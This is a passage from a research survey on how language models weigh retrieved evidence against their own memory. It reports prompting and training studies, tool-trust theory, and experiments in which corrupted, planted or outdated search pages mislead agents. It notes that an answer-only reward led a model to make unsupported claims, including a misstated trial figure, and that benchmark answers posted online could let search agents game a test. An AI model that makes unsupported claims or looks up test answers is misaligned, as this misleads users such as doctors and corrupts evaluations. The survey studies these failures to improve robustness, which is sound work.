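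- Repeating the question helped somewhat. In a search agent's input, the question comes first and may end up far above the pages. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed checks with the whole prompt repeated after each opened page, and 41 of them succeeded. They reran only the failures, though, so some of the 41 may be luck, and any right answers that the change would have spoiled are missing from the count.
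- Requiring a final verdict, with "cannot verify" as an option, lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose, in a check without search.

Putting the right page into the prompt had a larger effect than asking for sources. Gemma's endorsements of the old club fell from 14 to zero, and gpt-oss-20b's fell from 11 to one. Qwen3-8b, the smallest of the three models, still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases. A rule in the prompt that ranks evidence above the model's own beliefs might help there.

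Such a prompt would not have helped Luna when it was asked who runs PayPal. Luna searched once, opened no page, and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive, citing an article on the company's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Luna had evidence for its answer, but it needed a rule for choosing between an old source and a new one, which FreshPrompt's dates are meant to provide.

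### Why a fixed ranking can't suit every case

Current models often follow a document without being told to. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions that all five could answer, each with a plausible document supporting a wrong option, and asked only for a short justification and a letter. On every test set except one with blatantly false evidence, the models picked the document's answer in most cases. Only about a third of their responses mentioned that anything was wrong. Telling these models to put evidence first would strengthen a tendency they already have.

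Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, set out the problem mathematically. Give a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and let π be the share of cases in which the retrieved text is right. Any method that treats every case by the same rule, without using π, then has an average score of

score = π × (score on right texts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong texts).

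This is a straight line when plotted against π. Someone who knew π could pick the rule with the highest line at that point, so a single rule can be best everywhere only if it is best at both ends.

One experiment paired the same questions with different versions of a short extract from the database Wikidata, including a correct one and one with a false answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the text or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on the correct extracts and −57 to −74 on the false ones. Two methods that started from memory avoided most of the loss on false extracts but scored only 40 and 1 on the correct ones. Answering from memory alone would have scored about −1, since the model was right on 43.4% of the questions and wrong on 44.6%.

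Suppose a method scores 70 with right texts and −65 with wrong ones, which is within those ranges. It beats memory alone once π exceeds about 47%. If a search tool returns correct text nine times out of ten, following it is clearly better, and it is reasonable to prompt the model to do so. If the collection is full of outdated or planted pages, the model should be prompted to favor its memory instead. The model can't estimate π from a single passage, so whoever writes the prompt has to know something about the source.

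Allowing the model to use both sources didn't make it balance them either. When the prompt let Qwen use its own knowledge but the extract was false, it got only 8.2% right on questions it could answer alone. Pham Van and Tran raised this to 67.0% with a system that has the model write down what it knows before it answers, uses small trained components to judge how reliable those notes are, and lets the user set π. The system's advantage disappeared as the share of correct extracts approached 100%. On questions about housing law, where Qwen knew little, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt.

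## Can training make a model rely on evidence more than a prompt does?

A developer has to include an instruction to rely on evidence in every prompt, and the model may still not follow it. Training changes the model's weights, so the behaviour should persist without a reminder. Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, the model can learn to search well without learning to rely on what it finds.

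### Learning to search by trial and error

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small Qwen2.5 models this way. Each attempt has five steps:

1. The model receives a question, with instructions to reason first and to search whenever it lacks some knowledge.
2. Each query it writes brings back the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. The model reasons about the passages, then either searches again or answers.
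4. The program compares the answer with the answer key. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
5. Training adjusts the weights to favour the text of the attempts that scored well.

The cycle is the same as in ReAct, but nobody has to write example searches. The model learns by trial and error which queries lead to right answers. Step 5 leaves out the retrieved passages, because otherwise training would reward or penalize the model for text it didn't write. When they were included, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.3% on seven test sets instead of 43.1%.

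Jin and colleagues also trained the model without a search tool, so their averages show what search and training each add:

| Qwen2.5-7B | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| **No reinforcement learning** | 18.1% | 30.4% |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 27.6% | 43.1% |

The 30.4% comes from a single fixed retrieval. Two prompts that let the untrained model search repeatedly did worse, at 23.9% and 20.6%, so training beat them by 19 and 23 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 41% is a relative improvement over fixed retrieval, equal to 12.7 points. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but the gain over fixed retrieval was about 13 points both on those two test sets and on the other five.

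Better searching can't explain all of this gain, because training raised the score by 9.5 points even without a search tool. Some of the gain may just come from formatting, since exact matching gives zero to a right answer inside a full sentence, and training teaches the model to give the short form.

He, Yang and colleagues (2025) report results in *WebSeer* that fit this explanation. They used a language model to judge answers, which can accept different wordings. On samples from the same seven test sets, a Search-R1 model with 14 billion parameters averaged 62.0%, while an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B with tools averaged 62.5%. The two may have had different tools, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Search-R1's advantage depends heavily on the scoring and on how well the ordinary model is set up.

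WebSeer, a 14-billion-parameter model built by He and colleagues, learned in two stages. It first trained on example searches, some of which showed a wrong answer, a check that caught the error, and another attempt. Then, during reinforcement learning, it could submit several answers to a question and see the score of each, but every extra submission reduced its reward. Its searches grew from 3.8 to 8.6 tool calls per SimpleQA question.

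WebSeer scored 90.0% on SimpleQA, which is high for such a small model, but most of that score doesn't come from the training. The paper's other SimpleQA figures appear to come from runs with a local copy of Wikipedia, and they allow this comparison:

| SimpleQA accuracy | Local Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B with tools** | 65.4% | 85.7% |
| **WebSeer** | 78.9% | 90.0% |

Giving the untrained model the open web added 20 points, more than training added with either source. With the better source, training added only 4.3 points. WebSeer's prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge, so those 4.3 points may not be due to training alone. Smaller models gained little from the same training and often produced repetitive text or tool calls that didn't work.

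### When the model already knows the answer

The reward in Search-R1 depends only on whether the answer matches the answer key, so a model that retrieves a passage, ignores it and answers correctly from memory earns the full reward.

How much a model needs evidence to earn rewards in training depends on what it already knows. Without search, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got only 13% of Natural Questions and 18% of HotpotQA right, so it probably needed evidence for most of the rewards it earned in training. On multiple-choice medical exams, however, a model can get more than half of the questions right without any evidence.

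In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for such exams. The model looks up clinical guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, then explains its answer and cites a source for each claim. The researchers first trained it on 38,000 example searches, then used reinforcement learning in two versions. One rewarded only the answer, while the other also rewarded faithfulness, meaning that the cited sources support the claims.

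In the faithful version, a separate program estimates the probability that the cited text supports each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the model gets 1 for a right answer plus half the average probability. If any claim falls short, it gets nothing for the answer and loses 0.25. Leaving out two smaller terms, which concern the relevance and number of searches, some possible rewards are:

- 1.45 for a right answer whose claims have an average probability of 0.9
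- 0.45 for a wrong answer with equally good support
- −0.25 for a right answer with one unsupported claim.

So the model does better with a well-supported wrong answer than with a right answer that includes an unsupported claim.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the retrieved evidence. On 800 questions, they replaced everything the models retrieved with text retrieved for other questions. In another run, they replaced it with a notice that nothing relevant had been found.

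| | Example searches only | Rewarded for the answer | Also rewarded for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal evidence | 69.64% | 74.56% | 75.12% |
| Accuracy, irrelevant text | 61.25% | 69.38% | 58.50% |
| Loss from irrelevant text | 8.39 points | 5.18 points | 16.62 points |
| Accuracy, no evidence | 57.88% | 67.75% | 54.63% |
| Claims without support | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

A larger loss indicates greater use of evidence because swapping the text can't change an answer that never depended on it. The outcome-trained model lost only 5.18 points, so it could have given most of its right answers without the evidence it had looked up. The faithful model lost 16.62 points, so many more of its right answers depended on what it had looked up.

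The faithful model lost even more points (20.49) with no evidence than with irrelevant text, so confusion from the irrelevant text doesn't explain the difference. Some of its lost answers may have been refusals, which would also suggest that it relied on its sources. The losses are approximate because the normal scores seem to cover the full exams, not just the 800 questions. But with irrelevant text, both models were tested on the same 800 questions, and the faithful one scored 10.9 points lower.

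Under normal conditions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.56 points, about as much as it varies between training runs. Relying on evidence did improve the explanations. The share of claims that had no citation, or whose cited text didn't support them, fell from 31.8% to 4.7%.

In one example, both models correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes who had survived a heart attack. The outcome-trained model looked up one guideline and added from memory that empagliflozin cuts major cardiovascular events by 38%. The drug's trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The faithful model looked up the trial and correctly reported the 38% reduction as applying to cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who saw only the two recommendations couldn't have known which explanation to trust.

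Rewarding only the answer also seems to have made the model better at answering without evidence. It scored 4.9 points higher than the model trained only on example searches when both had normal evidence, and 9.9 points higher when neither had any. Much of the apparent improvement in research may therefore come from better recall or exam technique.

### Training on cases where memory fails

The faithfulness reward discourages the model from giving unsupported answers from memory. Developers can achieve something similar by training the model on examples in which its memory is wrong.

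Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, did this with altered passages. In one example, the text describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as the US president. The question asks who is head of state in Moore's country. The researchers paired two answers, a preferred one that follows the text (Komšić) and a rejected one that follows the facts (Charles III). They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which minimises

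loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is the same probability before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

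Bi and colleagues compared this training directly with prompting, on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers. The best prompt was Zhou and colleagues' request for Bob's opinion, plus an instruction. These are the memorization ratios:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.6% | 15.1% | 43.9% | 1.3% |
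| Llama-3-8B | 53.4% | 22.9% | 51.8% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 18.8% | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 50.7% | 22.7% | 49.7% | 12.4% |

Preference training beat the best prompt on every model and needed no special prompt wording. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had almost no effect, so the training evidently had to mark answers from memory as worse. Preference training worked less well when a question required several altered facts, with memorization ratios of 19–28%, compared with 24–66% for the best prompt.

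As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a model succeeds here by repeating a false statement, so a higher score does not mean more accurate answers. The trained Llama-2 model gave the false answer 88.9% of the time, up from 50.8%.

A model should also notice when its evidence is missing. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by removing evidence in rounds. The model labels a claim as supported, refuted or undecidable and cites the sentences behind its verdict. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four more rounds. Their measure of the immediate effect is

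sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀,

where a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ is the accuracy after the first one. A model that abandons every correct verdict when its evidence disappears scores 100%.

Llama-3.1-8B often kept its verdict. After losing the sentence that supported the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", a fact-checking model of this kind might cite an unrelated sentence or none at all. The training method, called REAL, shows the model each claim twice. One copy comes with the full text and the right verdict. The other comes without the supporting sentences, and the right response is "not enough information". The repeated rounds are part of the test, not of the training. The results on FEVER were:

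| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less responsive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute this to reliance on parametric knowledge, but there may be a simpler cause. They left out all the claims that FEVER labels as undecidable, so the ordinarily fine-tuned model was apparently never trained on examples of "not enough information" and may not have learned to use that label. A fairer comparison would have included such claims in its training.

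REAL's effect carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, where sensitivity was 92–96% with no further training. The drawback was clearest on the climate claims, where accuracy with all the evidence present was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for the climate claims consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and the model may have withheld too many verdicts because no single sentence seemed sufficient.

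Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep a model from learning any facts during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A placeholder stays the same throughout a document, so the model can still follow the text, but its number doesn't identify the same entity in other documents. When someone uses the model, a program replaces the names in each question and passage, then restores them in the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models of the same design on the same text with the names left in.

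In the largest run, on 20 billion tokens, the model without names scored 3.7% on a closed-book test of simple facts, compared with 33.8% for its ordinary twin. With a Wikipedia search tool, in a run on 10 billion tokens, it did better than the ordinary model:

| With a search tool | Ordinary model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| Natural Questions, unsupported answers | 21.5% | 13.2% |
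| Natural Questions, how often it searched | 41% | 56% |
| FEVER, F1 score | 80.6% | 84.8% |

Searching more often probably explains part of the gain. The placeholders may also make reading easier, since the label PERSON shows what kind of thing the answer is. But easier reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied the anonymization at the time of use.

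These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 3 billion weights, and they needed extra training for each test. They would also be at a disadvantage in harder searches, because a model that has learned no names can't generate a candidate to check.

### What training costs compared with a prompt

A prompt adds a few tokens to each request, and anyone can change it in minutes. It also works on commercial models whose weights users can't alter. WebSeer's reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). MedAgent-R1's took about 440 GPU-hours, after two larger models had produced 50,000 example searches for the researchers to filter. Cohen and colleagues' approach is the most expensive because a developer has to pretrain the model from scratch.

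Training can have a more lasting effect than a prompt. Preference training worked without special prompt wording, and REAL worked on subjects that weren't in its training data. Training can also counteract a prompt's instructions. MedAgent-R1's prompt includes an instruction not to make claims beyond the model's sources, yet the version trained only on answers made unsupported claims almost twice as often as the version it started from. So an evidence-first prompt may fail because the model's training rewarded something else.

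The durability of a trained preference is a disadvantage when the sources are unreliable. Someone who learns that a document collection is full of errors can rewrite a prompt, but a trained preference is harder to switch off. Steering the model's activations might be one way to do it. It is unclear how well these preferences survive when a developer later trains the model for other tasks.

Training a model to rely on supplied text doesn't have to erase its existing knowledge. When Bi and colleagues tested their models without a passage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the scores changed by about two points at most. MedAgent-R1's faithful version made less use of its existing knowledge when the search failed, but it presumably retained most of the knowledge the outcome-trained version had, since both came from the same model.

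The cost of those failures can be estimated from the MedAgent-R1 results. Let q be the share of questions for which the search works normally, and suppose that it returns irrelevant text for the rest. The faithful model is then more accurate when

75.12q + 58.50(1 − q) > 74.56q + 69.38(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 95%. Even that is generous, since its lead under normal conditions could be due to chance. If only the answer matters, the outcome-trained model is the safer choice. If a doctor has to check the reasoning, the faithful one may be worth the loss, because an explanation that doesn't match its sources can mislead even when the answer is right. This calculation covers only irrelevant text. False text that looks relevant could do more damage to a model trained to follow its sources.

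Of these experiments, only Bi and colleagues' compares training against an evidence-first prompt on the same models and questions. WebSeer combines training with a prompt, and MedAgent-R1 compares different rewards. Like the prompt experiments, none of these directly tests a current model on facts that have changed since its training. The trained models were also all small, with at most 14 billion weights, and He and colleagues found that whether training helped depended heavily on model size.

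## When does trusting retrieved evidence make answers worse?

A model that has learned to follow its sources will follow bad ones too, and sometimes even a correct result leads it to a wrong answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, give an example in which a model had to calculate the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. Before using a tool, it gave a probability of 0.99 to the right option, which accepted both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. It then ran a Python calculation, which returned 98,770 for both. The model switched to an option that contained only the number, again with 99% confidence, reasoning that a single value was more direct.

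Zhao and colleagues argue that whether a tool helps or harms depends on how strongly the model already believed the right answer.

### A weighted average of two beliefs

Their theory follows one number, the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer, and expresses it as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. After the model uses a tool, its new log-odds are a weighted average of its earlier log-odds and the log-odds that the tool's result supports:

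new log-odds = (1 − λ) × earlier log-odds + λ × tool's log-odds.

The weight λ runs from 0, where the model ignores the tool, to 1, where it adopts whatever the tool supports. Here are two cases with λ = 0.5, with log-odds in brackets:

| Earlier belief in the correct answer | Belief the tool supports | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (2.20) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.79 (1.30) |
| 0.20 (−1.39) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.50 (0) |

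The same weight on retrieved evidence that helps an unsure model makes a well-informed one less sure. If a model holds the right answer at 0.90 and the tool supports it at only 0.30, the model's belief in that answer falls to 0.66 after one result and to 0.48 after a second. One weak result therefore isn't enough to change the answer, but repeated misleading results can be.

Averaging the two log-odds is a debatable assumption, though. In the first case the tool's result supports the correct answer, yet the model becomes less confident in it. If the result were independent evidence, the usual rules of probability would add the log-odds instead, and the model's confidence would rise to 0.93. Averaging makes more sense when the model replaces part of its own reasoning with the tool's result. Zhao and colleagues derive averaging by requiring the new belief to stay as close as possible to both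 old ones.

The theorem is about the best value of λ. The tool's log-odds vary from one result to the next, so let M be their average. The loss is −ln(new probability of the correct answer), which grows as belief in the correct answer shrinks. At λ = 0, the slope of the expected loss is

−(1 − p) × (M − earlier log-odds).

If the earlier log-odds are at least M, this slope is zero or positive. The loss curve is convex, so its slope never decreases as the tool's weight λ grows, and no positive weight reduces the loss. The best weight is therefore zero. If the earlier log-odds are below M, this slope is negative and a small positive weight reduces the loss.

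The theorem assumes that the model decides how much weight to give the tool before reading its output. Suppose a tool gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.50 the other half. Its average log-odds are 2.30, so under the theorem, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.92 (log-odds 2.44) should ignore it. But a model that could tell the two kinds of output apart should accept the first and ignore the second.

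The theorem also concerns belief in the correct answer, which nobody can observe when a deployed system answers a real question. A model trained before July 2026 might assign a 95% probability to Keir Starmer being prime minister and 1% to Andy Burnham. Its log-odds for the correct answer are then about −4.6, so by the theorem it should give weight to almost any article about Burnham's appointment. Another model might be 95% sure of an answer that is right, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a model because it is confident.

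### How often right answers became wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on three open models with four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering academic subjects, graduate-level science, olympiad physics and calculation. The models could run Python and search Wikipedia, and their instructions told them not to guess. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option before and after tool use, then counted how often a right answer became wrong:

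| Model | Earlier belief stronger than the tool's support | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5% | 0.1% |

The contrast partly follows from how the researchers divided the cases. Only a right answer can become wrong, and right answers are more common when the earlier belief was strong. The researchers also estimated the tool's support by averaging the model's belief after tool use in similar cases, so the middle column contains the kinds of cases in which belief tended to fall.

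To allow for this, they shuffled the changes in belief among cases and counted how many right answers would have dropped below a probability of 0.5. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figure was 6.1% after an ordinary shuffle and 10.2% after a shuffle among questions of similar difficulty, compared with 15.3% in the real data. The effect therefore seems real, but it is closer to 5 percentage points than 15 when measured against the shuffle that accounts for difficulty.

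The tools still raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's belief in the correct answer by 17 points on average. For Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's figures imply an average fall of about 8 points.

Too much trust in retrieved evidence doesn't explain all the errors. GPT-5 classified 5,725 wrong answers that the models gave after using tools. The evidence seemed to support the wrong answer in 36.6% of them, contradict it in 34.3% and be irrelevant in 27.1%. GPT-5's labels matched the majority view of human annotators on 72 of 100 examples. Where the evidence contradicted the answer, following it more closely might have prevented the error.

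### The same clue with different introductions

If the weight on evidence matters, a model should react differently to the same claim when the prompt makes it seem more or less authoritative. Zhao and colleagues tested this on questions that a model had first answered correctly and then got wrong after using a tool. Annotators rewrote the misleading part of each record as a short false clue. The researchers kept only cases where the model was still right and highly confident without the clue, then added the clue with one of four introductions:

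- Tool: an external tool now reports the clue.
- Context: the clue is additional reference information.
- Reflection: the model may have overlooked the clue in its earlier reasoning.
- Tool with a warning: the same as the first, plus a reminder that tools can hallucinate or return wrong numbers.

No tool actually ran, so only the wording differed. These are the shares of right answers that changed:

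| Model | Tool | Context | Reflection | Tool with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77.0% | 63.7% | 78.6% | 37.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 51.9% | 26.8% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5% | 41.9% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **49.8%** | **44.1%** | **69.2%** | **19.1%** |

The clue itself caused most of the harm. Given the introductions without a clue, Qwen3-Coder-30B changed only 2.0–9.8% of its answers. The wording of the introduction also had a large effect, but the results don't show that models defer to tools in particular. On average, suggesting that the model had overlooked something was more harmful than attributing the clue to a tool. For Qwen3.5-9B, the tool introduction was the least harmful of the three introductions without a warning.

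These rates are far higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases where similar information had already misled a model. Every clue was also false, so a warning could only help. The same warning might also make a model reject true clues, which matters a lot if most of what the tool returns is true.

### When a bad search is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared three versions of the same ReAct-style agent. One received normal search results, another received paragraphs from the wrong pages, and the third received no evidence and had to rely on what it knew. The instructions, the available actions and the limit of eight steps were the same for all three. The HotpotQA scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the FEVER scores are accuracy:

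| Test and model | Normal results | No evidence | Wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, the wrong pages were worse than no evidence. Suppose search works for a share q of the questions and returns wrong pages throughout for the rest. Qwen2.5-7B then does better on HotpotQA with search than without evidence when

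44.8q + 4.7(1 − q) > 22.3,

which requires q to be above 44%. For GPT-4o, which can answer more questions from memory, q must be above 79%.

However, the agents may not have believed anything false. The paragraphs were mostly irrelevant, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when given them. Many of its runs probably ended while it was still looking for a relevant page, and a missing answer scores zero, just like a wrong one. Accuracy of 3% or 11% on FEVER is also lower than guessing would produce, since a model only has to pick a label.

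More plausible evidence was still harmful. When the search returned only the distractor pages on related topics that HotpotQA supplies with each question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5. When only the first result was a distractor and later searches worked normally, it scored 39.1, recovering most of the drop from 44.8. A misleading first result therefore did much less damage when the agent could still find good evidence.

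Zhang and colleagues then tried two simple remedies on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the results corrupted. One was a sceptical prompt, which warned the agent that the tool might be unreliable. The other ran each query twice and passed on the result only if the two versions shared at least half of their words. Otherwise the agent was told that the search had found nothing. The changes in F1 score were:

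| Remedy and model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Sceptical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Repeated query, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Repeated query, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The prompt gave small but consistent gains. Repeating the query helped only Qwen, and the researchers' explanation is that a model that rejects bad evidence must rely on its own answer. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so its own answers were little help. At 70% corruption, repeating the query raised Qwen's success rate by 27.4 points on questions it could answer closed-book and made no clear difference on the others.

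The check also throws away good evidence. With 30% of results corrupted at random, 70% are good, but both versions are good only 49% of the time. In the experiment, 51% of results passed. The check blocked every corrupted result, but only because the errors were random. A search engine that returns an outdated page will probably return the same page when the agent repeats the query, so the two results will agree and the page will pass the check.

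In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) varied the quality of evidence more finely by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They controlled how often the documents were relevant, true and from a credible source. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Several open-weight agents answered confidently from sources with obvious warning signs, such as the address of a known fake-news site.

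Yet the agents answered many HotpotQA questions from memory when every document was false. They had up to 100 tool calls, and the false documents were meant to contain severe errors, which should be easier to reject than the subtler ones in ClashEval. So agents can sometimes rely on what they know, at least when the question is familiar and the evidence is badly wrong.

The right response to unreliable evidence may be to abstain, which models with search are less likely to do on unanswerable questions, as the over-searching tests found. Rousseau and colleagues therefore give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − ρ for abstaining, where

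ρ = share from credible sources × share relevant × share true.

Abstaining scores 0.5 if half the documents are false but otherwise perfect, and 0 if every document is reliable. An agent that runs out of tool calls gets the same score as one that abstains, although a user would probably prefer an honest refusal to a search that never produces an answer.

### Questions that attract bad pages

Real searches can return conflicting or useless pages without any tampering. SEAL-0, the set of 111 questions on which Kietkajornrit and colleagues tested their planner, is the hardest part of a benchmark built around such searches. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, describe how six researchers spent eight months writing questions that look natural but lead Google to mix right and misleading answers or to return no right answer at all. For SEAL-0, they kept only questions that five models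 failed on every one of 10–15 attempts. The larger SEAL-Hard set has 254 questions, including those 111. Accuracy on SEAL-Hard was:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |

Search made two of these models less accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini lost only about five questions, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1's loss is larger and fits the theory. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions about 2025, where it had scored zero without search, it rose to 5.4%. Search did harm where the model already knew some answers and helped a little where it knew none. (A second table in the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's overall scores as 19.3% and 15.4%, which would make the loss much smaller.)

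The researchers used FreshPrompt to paste Google results into DeepSeek-R1's input, so the model didn't control its own searches and couldn't recover from a bad query as an agent can. FreshPrompt also lowered GPT-4.1's score from 15.0% to 14.6%, while OpenAI's built-in search raised it to 20.5%.

Models also fail on many questions when the pages are good. When the researchers supplied only the documents with the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2%, much higher than their scores with search.

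Pham and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can amplify noise in search results, and call reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini highly vulnerable to it. Their main table doesn't support this for o3-mini, whose score rose from 12.6% to 14.2% with search. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *IRB*, using 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia. In their tests, reasoning models were more reliable than others when the retrieved text was wrong or conflicted with the model's memory, or when the question had a false premise. GPT-5's results are also evidence against a general weakness in reasoning models.

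Newer models score higher on these questions but still get many wrong. GPT-5 scored 43.2% on SEAL-0 with tools, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest score on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard in May 2026, at 57.4%. However, the questions and answers are on Hugging Face, where a search agent can find them. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, blocked known copies and searches that named the benchmark. With those safeguards, their own 9-billion-weight agent scored 50.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 42.3%. Better searching can still help, even though these questions were chosen for their bad search results. *Seer* (2026) raised the score of a 397-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.5% to 40.5% by guiding its choice of search steps.

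### Choosing between the two answers

A system can answer each question once from memory and once with retrieved evidence, then choose between the two answers, instead of giving the evidence the same weight for every question. The choice has to depend on something the system can observe. It can't depend on the system's confidence in the correct answer, because the system doesn't know which answer is correct.

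Zhao and colleagues use certainty. Their method, called CASE, reads the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gives to the n options at the end of each attempt and calculates

certainty = 1 + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n.

Certainty is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when the options are equally likely. With four options, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a certainty of 0.88, while probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0 give 0.50. With one attempt of each kind, CASE picks the more certain answer. With a larger budget, it weights each attempt's vote by its certainty, adds up the votes, and runs more attempts on the side with weaker support.

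In one example, Python returned 0.625 for a question about fractions, but the model then chose a wrong option and divided its probability between two options. Without the tool, it chose the right option with near certainty, so CASE kept that answer.

With one answer from memory and one with tools, CASE raised accuracy over a random choice between them by 3.8 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B, 2.5 for Nemotron 3 Nano and 2.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Where the two answers differed, CASE was right 37.7% of the time for Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 28.2% for a random choice. The paper's figures imply that always keeping the answer from memory would have scored about 30% on these questions, and always accepting the one with tools about 27%, both close to the random choice. Both answers were wrong on 43.7% of these questions, so even a perfect choice would have scored only 56.3%.

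Models are often certain of wrong answers, so certainty is an imperfect guide. When a model answered wrongly after seeing evidence that contradicted its answer or was irrelevant, it still gave that answer a probability of at least 0.8 in 98.2% of cases. CASE works as well as it does because it compares two certainties instead of relying on either alone. But the test questions had fixed answers, and most required reasoning. Like Yao and colleagues' memory-first rule, certainty is less reliable for facts that have changed.

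Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, also use the model's own probabilities but try to measure whether the evidence supports the answer. Let D be the direct answer from memory, R the answer with retrieved passages, and ℓ the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer. The method calculates two margins:

memory margin = ℓ(R given question) − ℓ(D given question)

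evidence margin = [ℓ(R given question and passages) − ℓ(R given passages)] − [ℓ(D given question and passages) − ℓ(D given passages)].

The memory margin measures how plausible the retrieved answer looks without the passages. It is usually negative, because D is the answer that the model preferred when it saw only the question. The evidence margin measures how much more the question raises the probability of R than of D when the passages are in view. Subtracting the score from the passages alone stops a name from winning just because it appears often. TrustMargin chooses R when

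memory margin + 0.5 × evidence margin > −1.5.

The researchers tested this on two sets of questions that combine several facts, using 20 Wikipedia passages for each. The average F1 scores, including what a perfect choice between the two answers would have achieved, were:

| Model | Memory only | With retrieval | TrustMargin | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
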